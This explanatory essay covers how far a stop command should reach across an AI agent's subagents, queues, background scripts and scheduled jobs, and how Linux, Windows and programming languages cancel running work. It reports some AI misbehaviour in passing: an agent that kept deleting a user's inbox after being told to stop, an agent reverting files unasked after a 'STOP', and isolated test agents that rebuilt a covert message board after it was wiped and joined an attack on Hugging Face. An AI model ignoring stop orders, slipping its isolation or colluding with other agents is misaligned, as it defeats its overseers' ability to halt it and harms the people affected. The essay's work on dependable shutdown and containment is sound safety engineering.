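# What a stop command should cancel when an AI agent has queued and parallel subtasks

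## What may be running when someone says stop

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing a file or paying a customer, and ordinary software to carry them out. An agent can work for hours, run several tasks at once and start other agents to help. A stop command is any instruction to end work under way, whether a person types or clicks it or another program sends it. The target of the command is obvious when an agent does one thing at a time, but much less so when there are parallel tasks, queued work and helper agents, and people who type "stop" seldom say what they mean by it.

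Suppose a shop asks its agent to process 200 refund requests. The agent puts them in a queue and starts four subagents, which are agents that do part of another agent's work. Each subagent handles one request at a time and takes 10 seconds per request, so together they process 24 a minute. The first agent, the parent, has also started a background script that exports a report and scheduled an email for the next morning. After five minutes, the user types "stop". By then, 120 refunds are done, 4 are in progress and 76 are waiting in the queue.

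### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send money on its own, so a second program has to do these things. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness and includes in it everything a multi-step agent needs between the person and the company that provides the model.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The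 loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Joshi calls one request to the model, plus the tool runs that follow it, a step. A run is one complete execution of an agent on one request, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model usually runs on the provider's server, which the harness reaches over the internet. Codex makes every request self-contained, so the model does no work for the agent between requests. That makes the model the easiest part to stop. Nous Research's *agent loop*, a page on the company's Hermes agent, describes a wrapper around each model request that lets a user interrupt it midway. Interrupting the request prevents the next choice of action but does not stop a tool that is already running. An essay on tianpan.co also points out that the model's text stops cleanly, while a tool may already have sent a request to another company's calendar or queued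 an email.

Many agents also keep a plan. In Codex, a tool called `update_plan` records it as a list of steps. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar task list whose entries are marked pending, in progress or complete. The model reads such a list when it chooses what to do next, so deleting the list changes the agent's later choices but doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to something else. One exception is the "dynamic workflows" described in Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, in which a script holds the plan and starts the subagents, so dropping the plan would mean ending a running program.

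A subagent runs its own loop, with its own conversation and requests to the model. In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, so the parent keeps working and receives the result later in a notification. By mid-2026, these subagents could start their own subagents, down to five levels. A run and everything it started, directly or through its subagents, form a task tree, and the user who types "stop" may have seen only the top of it.

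The refund job also has three parts that don't involve a model. The queue is a list of work items kept separately from the agents that take items from it, and this one is durable, meaning it survives when those agents crash or restart. The export script is a background process, a program that the harness has started and no longer waits for. The email is a scheduled job, which consists of a stored instruction and a time until it runs the next morning.

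### Where the work is at second 300

| Part of the job | Where it is | If the parent's process disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's wait for results | The parent's harness process | It ends |
| The parent's plan | The record of the conversation | It survives as text if the record is on disk |
| The four subagents | The parent's process or processes of their own, with model requests on the provider's server | They end if they share the parent's process and may continue if they don't |
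| The 4 refunds in progress | A tool on the harness's machine, or already the payment company's system | Any refund that has reached the payment company goes ahead |
| The 76 waiting refunds | The durable queue | They stay there for any worker that connects |
| The export script | A child process, meaning a program that the harness started on the same machine | It ends or runs on, depending on how the harness started it |
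| The email | A scheduler or the email company's system | It goes out in the morning |

The parent, which is the only part the user has been talking to, is doing the least. It is waiting.

Whether subagents outlive their parent depends on the product, and often on features that engineers added for reliability. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes running the agent and its code in one container, and notes that "when the container dies, the run dies with it." Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted service avoids this by separating the session log, the harness and the environment where commands run. After a crash, a new harness can fetch the log and continue from the last recorded event. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions on a user's own computer that run under a separate supervisor process.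 These sessions keep working after the user closes the window or the shell, but stop when the machine shuts down.

OpenClaw, another agent system, falls between these designs. Its subagents share one gateway process, so restarting the gateway interrupts them. But OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes a recovery procedure that sends interrupted subagents a message to resume once the gateway is back, with a limit on how often it will revive the same one. This helps after an accidental crash, but if someone kills the parent to stop the refunds, the refunds may start again.

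Whether a child process ends can depend on how the agent is stopped. According to Anthropic, a background command in Claude Code keeps running while the agent answers other questions, and the program cleans it up on exit. Joshi tried two ways of ending a command in Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. When the process running the agent loop died, the command died with it in all three runs. When the user pressed Stop, the command kept running, so the two results were the reverse of what a user would want. These are a handful of trials on one harness by its builder, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is.

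Nothing that happens to the parent's process affects the queue, the scheduler or the payment company. The email company's server can send the email even if no program is running on the shop's machine, so somebody has to contact that system to cancel it.

### Three ways to read the command

On the narrowest reading, "stop" ends the parent's current step. Claude Code's Esc key works roughly this way. It stops the current response or tool call, but killing the background subagents takes a separate shortcut. In the refund job, the current step is a wait. Ending it frees the parent to talk to the user, but the subagents continue at 24 refunds a minute and complete all 80 unfinished refunds by second 500. The export also finishes, and the email goes out.

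Someone might instead take "stop" to mean that the parent should drop its plan. Suppose the plan has two entries left, to collect the results and to write a summary. Dropping the plan cancels those two steps, but the same 80 refunds still go through because the subagents take their work from the queue and never check the parent's plan.

Ending the four subagents does more. Each of the 4 refunds in progress is either paid or not, depending on how far it had got, so the total paid is between 120 and 124. The other 76 stay in the queue with no worker running to pay them, and the job looks finished to the user. Once a worker restarts, perhaps because a colleague launches the same agent on Monday or a recovery procedure runs as designed, those 76 refunds go out, long after the user said stop.

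Any of these readings could be right. A user who wants to correct a misunderstanding may want only the current step to end, while a user who has just seen money going to the wrong customers wants all 80 refunds held back, and probably the email too.

### One refund from decision to payment

The 4 refunds in progress may be at different stages. A subagent takes request 121 from the queue, and its harness sends the request to the model with the shop's refund rules. The model replies with a tool call that gives an order and an amount. The harness checks that the agent has permission and starts the payment tool, which sends an instruction to the payment company. The payment company moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the subagent marks the request as done in the queue.

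An effect is a change outside the agent system, such as moving money, sending an email or deleting a file. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, dates an effect to its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself. For an email this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money. Reading the refund rules and choosing an amount come before the commit point, so the system can discard that work without affecting anyone outside. After the commit point, the shop can only try to offset the refund with a new action, such as charging the customer again, which can fail.

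A stop can also arrive after the tool has sent its instruction but before the confirmation comes back. If the work ends there, the subagent's record contains a payment call with no result, and the money may or may not have moved. An agent that assumes the call failed and tries again may refund the customer twice. For calls cut off this way by a crash, Joshi suggests a placeholder result with a message that the outcome is unknown and the model should check before repeating the call.

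Cooperative cancellation is a request to stop that the running code must detect and act on, so it has no effect on code that never checks for it. A subagent that detects the stop request before starting the payment tool can put request 121 back in the queue and exit cleanly. As Joshi points out, code that checks only once per step can still start a tool after the stop request arrives. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this, but requires more checks.

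Forced termination ends the work from outside, before it can clean up. It works on code that doesn't respond to stop requests, but it leaves no record of whether the customer has the money. If the refund instruction has already reached the payment company, killing the subagent doesn't stop the refund.

### Scope, force and completion

The word "stop" runs together three questions, and a system can get any one of them right while getting another wrong.

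The scope of a stop command is the set of running, queued and scheduled work that it should end. The three readings above differ only in scope. One ends the parent's wait, another ends the parent's plan, and the third ends the subagents but not their queue.

A stop command can let subagents finish their current work, tell them to abandon it, or terminate them by force. Suppose the command covers the entire refund job. If each subagent may complete the refund it is working on, the shop pays 124 refunds and the last subagent finishes at second 310. If the subagents must abandon any refund that has not reached its commit point, the shop pays between 120 and 124, and each subagent can report what it did. Forced termination gives the same range, but the shop has to ask the payment company which refunds went through. Letting the work finish may be reasonable for a refund that takes 10 seconds,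 but it looks worse for a script that is deleting files. A request that relies on the agent to comply may also have no effect, as when an agent kept deleting a user's inbox in February 2026 despite orders to stop.

Acknowledging a stop command shows only that the command arrived, which is not enough for the system to report that the work has stopped. In another of Joshi's tests on Crewroom, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", yet in all three trials the command ran to its end and had its full effect. Khan's stricter standard is that no further effect of the run may occur once the caller has observed the stop. Khan's tests found widely used agent frameworks that break this rule. In the refund job, a message at second 301 that everything has stopped is false if one of the 4 refunds reaches its commit point at second 306, or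 if the email is still due in the morning and the user meant the stop to cover it.

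## Choosing how much a stop should cover

A stop command can cover anything from a single tool call to every agent that a person or company runs. The table lists six scopes, from narrowest to widest, and what each would do to the refund job at second 300.

| Scope of the stop | What ends | Refunds paid in the end | Export | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool call | The parent's wait for results | 200 | Finishes | Goes out |
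| Current turn | The parent's work on the user's latest message | 200 | Finishes | Goes out |
| Remaining plan | The parent's last two steps, collecting results and writing a summary | 200 | Finishes | Goes out |
| Task tree | The parent, the four subagents and the export script | 120 to 124, plus 76 more if another worker connects to the queue | Ends unfinished | Goes out |
| Session, with its queues and schedules | All of that, the 76 waiting refunds, the email and anything left over from the user's earlier requests | 120 to 124 | Ends unfinished | Cancelled |
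| All agents of one owner | All of that and every other agent the shop runs | 120 to 124 | Ends unfinished | Cancelled |

### When each scope is right

Ending only the current tool call suits a command that hangs, such as a test that never returns. The run continues, and the model receives notice of the interruption and selects the next step. In the refund job, that step may be to wait again.

Ending the current turn gives control back to the user so they can correct a misunderstanding. It isn't enough when something outside the turn, such as a subagent, keeps the work going. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of incidents that users of coding agents reported in public, describes another case. A user stopped Codex when it stalled while condensing a long conversation, but their next message started the same step again.

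Dropping the remaining plan suits a user who asked for a bug fix, a test and a release, then decides after seeing the fix that the release should wait. It doesn't stop work already handed to subagents, and removing a single item can cause errors in the steps that depend on it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent splits a job into subtasks that wait for each other's results. When the manager cancels a subtask, the system kills its process and puts a "cancelled" marker in place of its result, and the subtasks waiting for that result go ahead. If the refund job ran on this system, its summary could add up the work of three subagents and present the total as if it covered four.

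Stopping the task tree fits most delegated work, because the user asked for one result, however many subagents help to produce it. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, requires an agent that delegates work to ensure that its subagents, and their subagents in turn, respect a request to stop. Joshi requires the same of a harness and adds that a stop must withdraw any open request for the user's approval. Otherwise, a user who clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen could set off a step after the stop. However, this scope leaves stored work, such as the queue and the scheduled email, in place.

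The session scope includes that stored work, so it suits a user who wants nothing more to go out. But a session can last for days, so this scope would also cancel a weekly stock report that the user asked the same agent on Monday to send. A session can also hold messages that the user typed while the agent was busy. Joshi's rule is that the harness delivers each of these messages exactly once. A harness that followed this rule literally could stop the refunds and then give the agent the waiting message "also refund the March orders".

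Stopping every agent of one owner makes sense when nobody knows which agent is at fault, or when a thief has a password that all the agents use. The shop's order handling and customer support then stop too. The stop also has to prevent new agents from starting. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

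### What a bare "stop" should cover

When a user types only "stop", the system has to decide how much to cancel. A search found no studies of what people expect a stop button to cover. The nearest evidence is Yan's study, which ranked 1,161 public reports about three coding agents and reconstructed 30 incidents. In 17 of the 30, the control the user relied on existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Users' attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 incidents and partly in 8, and failed in another 8.

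Yan worked alone and chose well-documented incidents, so these counts are not failure rates. The sample also overrepresents emergencies, since few people report a stop that only corrected a misunderstanding. It suggests that users often can't tell how much a control affects, but doesn't show which scope they would choose. The default therefore has to depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

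On that basis, a stop should probably default to cancelling everything the user plausibly started with the current request, which is the task tree plus anything it has queued or scheduled. In the refund job, that covers the 4 refunds in progress, the 76 in the queue, the export and the email. This scope is narrower than the session, so it leaves out Monday's stock report and the shop's other agents.

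If the system stops too little, up to 80 refunds go out that the user wanted to prevent, and the shop has to try to charge customers again. If it stops too much, the subagents sit idle until the user tells them to carry on. Let *m* be the cost of missing work that the user wanted stopped, *r* the cost of stopping work that the user wanted to keep, and *p* the probability that the user meant the wide scope. The expected cost is *p* × *m* for the narrow stop and (1 − *p*) × *r* for the wide stop, so the wide stop is cheaper when *p* is greater than *r* / (*r* + *m*). If the refunds average $30, missing 80 of them costs $2,400. If a needless interruption costs $25 of somebody's time, the wide stop is the better choice when the chance that the user meant it is above about 1%.

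This argument fails when stopped work is hard to restart. An agent that is replacing the shop's price list may have deleted the old prices and loaded half of the new ones. A stop at that moment leaves half the products without a price, so *r* may be larger than *m*. Designers of industrial machines face the same problem. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a stop create no additional hazards, and notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as brakes or the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece. An agent's builder can likewise mark a few steps in advance for the agent to complete or undo before stopping. OpenAI's Model Spec also asks agents to prepare for an abrupt stop before they do anything irreversible, for example by making a backup or recording what they have done. These precautions reduce *r*.

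The usual argument for a narrow stop is that stopping wastes work. The manager agent in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* has instructions to let a subtask finish unless there is strong evidence that it can't recover, because cancelling wastes the worker's time and the effort of setting up its virtual machine. That is sensible when a system is deciding how to use its own computing time. It is a much weaker reason to limit a user's stop command, because it covers only the operator's losses and not the harm to a customer who receives the wrong refund. A system can also avoid most of the loss by halting work without discarding it.

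A stronger objection is that a stop could cancel background jobs the user meant to keep. Joshi allows such jobs to keep running after a stop, provided the harness tells the model. The proposed default already spares a job that the user started with a separate request. The export script is a harder case because the refund run started it. Letting it finish would do no harm, since it only reads orders and writes a file, but the harness can't determine that unless someone has recorded it. The simplest remedy is to label each job, when it starts, to determine whether it outlives the request. The workflow engine Temporal has a similar setting for what happens to a child task when its parent closes.

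### Pausing everything, then asking

Besides cancelling work or letting it run, a system can pause everything in the default scope and then ask the user what to cancel. If the user takes a minute to answer, pausing first makes the job finish about a minute late, while asking as the work continues means another 24 customers receive their money.

The agent can ask a short question, such as "76 refunds are waiting, the export is half done, and an email is due tomorrow. Should I cancel all of it or only some?" This would also meet one of Yan's recommendations, that a stop should leave a lasting change of state and show which actions were completed and which were cancelled. The user may want something in between, such as skipping only the refunds above $100.

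Pausing also has limits. It has to take effect in every branch at once, but Khan found that in the frameworks tested, one branch of an agent's work could continue past an approval gate while another branch waited there for an answer. For some work, a long pause can also be as harmful as a cancellation, which is another reason to mark that work in advance. For example, a paused database change may hold a lock that prevents customers from checking out, or a login may expire before the user replies.

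The pause also has to cover cleanup. In one of Yan's incidents, a user of Google's Gemini CLI typed "STOP" after the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that reverted the files without checking for unsaved work. Undoing something is a new action with its own effects, so the agent should offer to do it and wait for an answer.

Sometimes the user leaves without answering. The ISO standard has a good rule for this. An emergency stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset doesn't restart the machine. An agent following this rule would not restart the refunds if the user stayed silent or sent an unrelated message the next day.

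OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically. Asking the user once per stop is reasonable, but asking once per subagent is probably too often.

In an emergency, nobody should have to read a question before the pause takes effect. The ISO standard requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This is possible because the designers have already fixed the button's "span of control", the section of machinery that it stops. According to *Safety of machinery*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh, the span may be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. An agent product could do the same with two buttons, one labelled "stop this job" and the other "stop all agents", and treat a typed "stop" like the first.

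### Subagents that serve two parents

The default so far relies mainly on the task tree, but agents don't always form a tree. Suppose the four refund subagents send doubtful cases to a fraud checker, which has its own address-lookup agent. The shop's order agent uses the same fraud checker. A stop that ends every agent below the refund parent will also end the fraud checker, and new orders will pile up or go through unchecked.

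Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They represent each agent as a node and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The arrows never form a loop. At the top are roots, whose authority everyone accepts from the start, and here the root is the shop's owner. A node keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path of arrows still leads to it from a root. If *G* is the whole graph and the owner withdraws the edge *e*, the nodes that lose their authority are

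T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of nodes that some path from a root leads to, and the backslash means "except for". Put another way, a node loses its authority only if every path to it went through the withdrawn edge.

In the example, stopping the refund job withdraws the edge from the owner to the refund parent. Before the stop, paths from the owner led to eight agents: the refund parent, its four subagents, the order agent, the fraud checker and the lookup agent. Paths still lead to the last three afterwards, so the other five lose their authority. Working down from the refund parent would have stopped seven agents.

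If the owner stops the refund job and the order job together, the system has to calculate the result for both at once. If it calculates each stop separately, it keeps the fraud checker both times because the other job still supports it. Combining those results would leave the fraud checker and the lookup agent running with no one entitled to use them. Liu and colleagues tried nearly 40,000 combinations of withdrawn edges on random graphs, and in about 21% of the combinations, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have been stopped.

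Shared helpers seem common enough to plan for. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one parent. In 320 tests that withdrew one delegation from an agent with another parent, VERA's rule always preserved the agent and the downward sweep always stopped it. That result follows from the definitions, so the 13 in 25 figure is more informative, though the researchers chose the workflows. They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people and extracted 47 graphs, of which 31 had a node with several parents.

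The rule assumes that any one parent's authority is sufficient. If the shop required approval from both a manager and an accountant, losing either should end the work, and the formula would be wrong. The rule also covers an agent's authority but not the work it has already accepted. When the user stops the refunds, the fraud checker may still have three unfinished refund cases. VERA's rule lets it keep serving the order agent but doesn't end those cases. Every piece of work needs a tag identifying the run that requested it, so that the fraud checker can drop the refund cases and keep the orders. Proving that none of the stopped work remains in a shared agent is a further problem.

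### Bad data in other branches

A stop that covers only the task tree can also miss affected agents. Suppose a refund subagent writes a wrong exchange rate into a shared file, and the shop's bookkeeping agent reads it. The bookkeeping agent isn't part of the refund job, so it will keep posting wrong figures even after the refund job stops.

Zhan and colleagues built a system for this situation called Airlock, which records what each agent reads from the others. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses this record to find every agent that used the output, directly or through another agent, and treats their later work as contaminated. It can then apply a full quarantine, which pauses all the contaminated work and blocks its effects, or an "optimized cut." For the cut, Airlock looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the contaminated work from affecting the actions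 the operator wants to protect. It considers only blocks that can take effect before the harmful action is due.

One of their experiments used a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant then answered a user's request every two seconds, and 30% of the requests switched a desk lamp. Because the assistant's memory linked one conversation to the next, a bad schedule could affect everything it did later. The third agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised the alert either before the assistant had read it or 15 seconds after the assistant began work. They tested each response to the alert five times, using scripted workers instead of language models so that every response faced the same fault.

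When the late alert came, 7 wrong lamp commands had typically gone through and 13 more were still to come, the first of them 7.6 seconds later. The table shows the average results after that alert.

| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Commands from the independent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
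| Cut the planner's outgoing links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking only the source was as bad as doing nothing, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Stopping the team protected the lamp by shutting down the assistant. Blocking every device stopped all 10 of the independent agent's commands, although that agent had never touched the bad data.

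Tracing saved those 10 commands, but so did stopping the team, and full quarantine did no better than the team stop on any measure in the table. The optimized cut let the assistant keep answering, but its answers were contaminated. The design allowed this because the researchers had chosen to protect only the device commands. After the late alert, no response produced any correct answers. After the early alert, the simplest response, blocking the schedule at its source, was the best. It kept all 45 answers correct, while both versions of Airlock averaged 9.

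Their other tests support tracing more strongly. In 54 runs of larger workflows, where bad data could cross from one team to another, stopping the faulty agent's team prevented every wrong action in only 15 runs. Stopping every task downstream of the fault did so in all 54, but a typical run kept only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Both versions of Airlock also prevented every wrong action in all 54 runs, and a typical run kept 83% of that work with full quarantine and 100% with the optimized cut.

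They also tested Airlock with real language models, which prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar with one corrupted booking. Runs with one of the models, Qwen 3.8 27B, carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert without Airlock and none with it. When the planner had read the bad booking, full quarantine kept the assistant from answering any questions, while the optimized cut let it answer five of six correctly. When only one room's agent had read it, the other meeting rooms' agents completed all 20 of their scheduled lamp changes.

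All of this requires every message and device command to pass through Airlock's own software, which must be trustworthy, and the faulty agent must not be trying to evade it. The alert also has to identify the true source. When it identified only a later symptom, Airlock missed other branches fed by the same source in all nine runs of one workflow. Airlock can also be too slow. In a test with 63 agents, its record of which agents had read what fell up to 116 seconds behind, and Airlock prevented every wrong action after the alert in only 1 of 22 runs.

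A user who types "stop" seldom provides an alert of this kind. The user knows something is wrong, or has changed their mind, but can't say which output was bad or which agents have read it. Tracing is therefore better suited to the minutes after a stop, when the refund job is on hold and someone at the shop who has found the wrong exchange rate needs to know which other agents used it.

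## How operating systems and programming languages stop running work

Once the scope of a stop is settled, the harness still has to end the programs within that scope. Operating systems can end a program from outside it, and programming languages have their own methods for stopping tasks that share one program. These methods differ in how much work they stop and in whether programs and tasks can clean up before they end.

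Suppose the refund job's harness runs on Linux, and the export script has started a second program to compress the report. The harness, the script and the compressor are three processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory. The script is a child of the harness, and the compressor is a child of the script.

### What Ctrl-C sends

A signal is a short notice that the kernel, the core of the operating system, delivers to a process. When a user presses Ctrl-C in a terminal, the kernel sends the signal SIGINT to every process in the foreground job, according to *credentials(7)*, a page of the Linux manual. A job is a process group, meaning a set of processes with the same group number. Each group belongs to a session, and all processes in a session share one terminal. A child process inherits its parent's group and session, so if the harness is in the foreground and started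 the script without giving it a new group, one Ctrl-C signals the harness, the script and the compressor.

By default, SIGINT ends the process, but a program can instead ignore the signal, block it until later, or catch it with a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives (*signal(7)*). An export script with no handler ends immediately and may leave a partial report on the disk, which a handler could delete before the script exits. The harness normally has a handler because its user expects Ctrl-C to interrupt the agent rather than close the program.

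Ctrl-C often doesn't stop background work. An interactive shell gives each command its own process group, so a background command is outside the foreground group that Ctrl-C signals. A harness usually runs commands through a non-interactive shell, which leaves them in the same group but makes background commands ignore SIGINT. A background script inherits that setting and keeps running after Ctrl-C unless it installs its own handler. A full-screen terminal program can also read Ctrl-C as an ordinary keystroke, in which case the kernel sends no signal and the harness has to stop the script itself.

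Programs usually send SIGTERM to end another program. A process can catch, block or ignore it, just like SIGINT. It can't do any of these with SIGKILL, which forces termination. The usual procedure is to send SIGTERM, wait a few seconds for cleanup, and send SIGKILL to whatever remains. Repeating SIGTERM achieves little, because the kernel doesn't queue ordinary signals. If five SIGTERMs arrive while a process is blocking the signal, the process receives only one after unblocking it.

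### Why a child can outlive its parent

If someone sends SIGKILL only to the harness, the script and the compressor keep running. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, reproduced in *_Exit(3p)*, specifies that the end of a process "does not directly terminate its children." On Linux, the orphaned script gets a new parent, which according to *_exit(3)* is either the system's first process or the nearest ancestor that has registered to adopt orphans. The new parent has no information about the refund job and no instruction to stop the export.

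Closing a terminal often ends the programs in it because of one exception. When the process that leads a session exits, the kernel sends a SIGHUP signal to the terminal's foreground process group, which terminates its processes by default. A harness running as a server has no terminal, so this exception doesn't apply.

Another exception can restart work that a user has paused. If a parent's exit cuts a process group off from the rest of its session, and a process in the group is paused, the kernel sends the group SIGHUP and then SIGCONT, which resumes paused processes. SIGHUP terminates most programs, but an export script started with `nohup`, a command that makes a program ignore SIGHUP, would resume exporting. A harness that pauses work while the user decides what to cancel therefore has to keep running, or use a pause that lasts after the harness exits.

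The harness can avoid most of these problems by starting the script in its own process group and later sending SIGTERM, then SIGKILL, to the whole group. The compressor receives both signals because it inherited the script's group.

This works until a child leaves the group. A process can call `setsid`, which, according to *setsid(2)*, puts it alone in a new group and a new session with no terminal. The call fails if the process already leads a group, so programs meant to run on their own typically start a child, exit, and have the child make the call. If the compressor does this, a signal to the script's group doesn't reach it. The harness can also use `setsid` to start the script in a new session, so that the script has its own group to signal. The script then no longer receives Ctrl-C from the user's terminal, so the harness has to pass the stop on.

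### Control groups and the freezer

Linux has a stronger way to keep a process and its descendants together. A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel manages as a unit, and control groups can be nested. A child process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even if it calls `setsid`. If the harness places the script in a control group before the script starts anything, the compressor will be in that group too.

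The kernel presents each group as a folder of files. Writing "1" to the file `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in the groups below it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. This method also handles processes that start while the kill is under way. A harness that lists the script's descendants and kills them one at a time can miss a child that starts just after it makes the list.

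Writing "1" to `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in the group instead, which suits a system that pauses work before asking the user what to cancel. Freezing can take a moment, so the harness should wait until the group's `frozen` flag changes to 1 before reporting that the work has paused. If the user then cancels the export, the harness can kill the frozen processes without letting them run again. If the script needs to delete its partial file, the harness can send SIGTERM and then unfreeze the group. The script's SIGTERM handler should run before its main code continues, because the kernel checks for waiting signals before it returns control to a program.

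A group also has a `populated` flag, which is 1 while the group or any group below it contains a live process. The harness can read this flag to check whether the script and the compressor have exited.

Control groups have two weaknesses here. First, a process with enough permission can move itself or another process out of its group, so an agent with administrator rights could move the compressor out. Second, a control group contains only processes that descend from its members. If the script sends a long query to a database server, the server runs it in its own control group. Killing the script closes the connection, but the query may continue for a while.

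The power to stop a group should also be restricted. Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, proposed a warning that anyone who can write to `cgroup.kill` or `cgroup.freeze` can kill or freeze everything in the group, even processes they could not normally signal. This lets a stop button work without full administrator rights, but it is also a reason not to give agents write access to those files.

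### What systemd does when a service stops

Many Linux servers run long-lived programs as services under systemd, which puts each service in its own control group. If the refund harness is a service, an administrator can stop it with one command, and the `KillMode` setting determines what happens to the export. The table is based on *systemd.kill(5)*.

| `KillMode` | The harness | The export script and compressor |
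|---|---|---|
| `control-group` (the default) | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL if it is still running after a timeout | The same |
| `mixed` | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after the timeout | SIGKILL once the harness has exited or the timeout has passed, with no earlier SIGTERM |
| `process` | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after the timeout | They run on |
| `none` | No signal, only the service's own stop command if it has one | They run on |

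The manual advises against the last two because processes can keep running even though systemd lists their service as stopped. The default is best for the export because it gives the script a chance to remove its partial file. `mixed` suits a harness that shuts down its own children in a particular order, since systemd then sends SIGKILL to any that are still running.

The timeout is normally 90 seconds, which is long for an agent that moves money. If subagents run as separate processes under the default setting and ignore SIGTERM, each could pay 9 more refunds in that time, for a total of 36. A shorter timeout reduces that number but gives programs that respond to SIGTERM less time to clean up.

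### Job objects on Windows

Windows groups processes with job objects. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a child process joins its parent's job by default, and a process can't leave a job once it has joined. When the harness terminates the job, every process in it ends, including those in nested jobs. Microsoft notes that the processes can't delay or handle the termination, so any cleanup has to happen first.

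A job can also end its processes when the harness crashes. The harness sets the job's "kill on close" option and keeps the only handle to the job (the reference a program uses to control it). Windows closes a program's handles when the program exits, and closing the job's last handle kills every process in the job. Microsoft's *Destroying all child processes (and grandchildren) when the parent exits* demonstrates this with a short program. With that option set, the export script and the compressor would end along with the harness, whereas on Linux they would keep running by default.

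Processes can also end up outside a job. The job's creator can allow child processes to break away when they start, and a process started through `Win32_Process.Create`, an interface for managing Windows computers, doesn't join the caller's job. If the harness starts the script first and then assigns it to the job, a crash between those two steps leaves the script running with nothing to end it. Since Windows 10, the harness can prevent this by naming the job when it creates the process, so that the script belongs to the job before it runs any code, as Microsoft's *A more direct and mistake-free way of creating a process* explains.

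macOS has neither control groups nor job objects, so a coding agent on a Mac has to rely mainly on process groups.

### Passing a stop request inside one program

None of this helps when several agents share a process. If the four refund subagents run as tasks inside the harness, killing the process would end all four and the parent agent, which the user may still want to talk to. The program needs a way to cancel some of its tasks and keep running.

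Go and .NET pass the cancellation request along as an ordinary value. A Go function receives a context, an object with a channel that closes when somebody cancels the work. Cancelling one context also cancels every context derived from it, so the harness can derive each subagent's context from the refund job's and cancel all four subagents' contexts with one call. The call returns without waiting for the subagents to finish, and a subagent that never checks its context keeps paying refunds.

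In .NET, a cancellation token serves the same purpose. The harness keeps a token source, which can request cancellation, and gives each subagent a token, which can only be used to check for a request. A subagent can therefore respond to a stop without being able to stop the others. It can check the token itself or call a method that throws an exception if cancellation has been requested. A helper that never received the token won't respond to the request.

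Python and Kotlin deliver a cancellation request as an exception, an error that interrupts a function and passes up through its callers until one of them handles it. In asyncio, Python's standard library for concurrent tasks, cancelling a task raises a `CancelledError` in it at the next opportunity, usually where it is waiting for something. The task can catch the exception and continue, so Python's *Coroutines and Tasks* describes cancellation as a request. Kotlin runs tasks as coroutines, functions that can pause and resume. Most library functions that pause a coroutine raise an exception if it has been cancelled, but code running a long calculation has to check for cancellation itself.

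Exceptions save the programmer from checking for cancellation at every step, but code that catches every exception can handle a cancellation as if it were an ordinary error. If a refund subagent does this and retries a payment after any error, it will treat the cancellation as a failed payment and may send the refund again. Python's designers put `CancelledError` outside the family of ordinary errors so that the common `except Exception` doesn't catch it, though a bare `except` still does.

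### Structured concurrency

All four languages also let a program start a task without keeping track of it. The harness may then have no record of the task when the stop arrives. Structured concurrency prevents this with a rule that no child task may outlive the block of code that started it. If a function starts four subagents inside such a block, the function can't move past the end of the block until all four have finished, failed or responded to cancellation.

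Trio, a Python library built around this rule, calls the block a nursery. Tasks can start only in a nursery, so they always form a tree. If one task fails, the nursery cancels the rest and waits for them to finish. Kotlin's coroutine scopes work the same way, though a programmer can bypass them by starting a task in the global scope. In Go and .NET, the programmer has to write the code that waits for tasks to finish.

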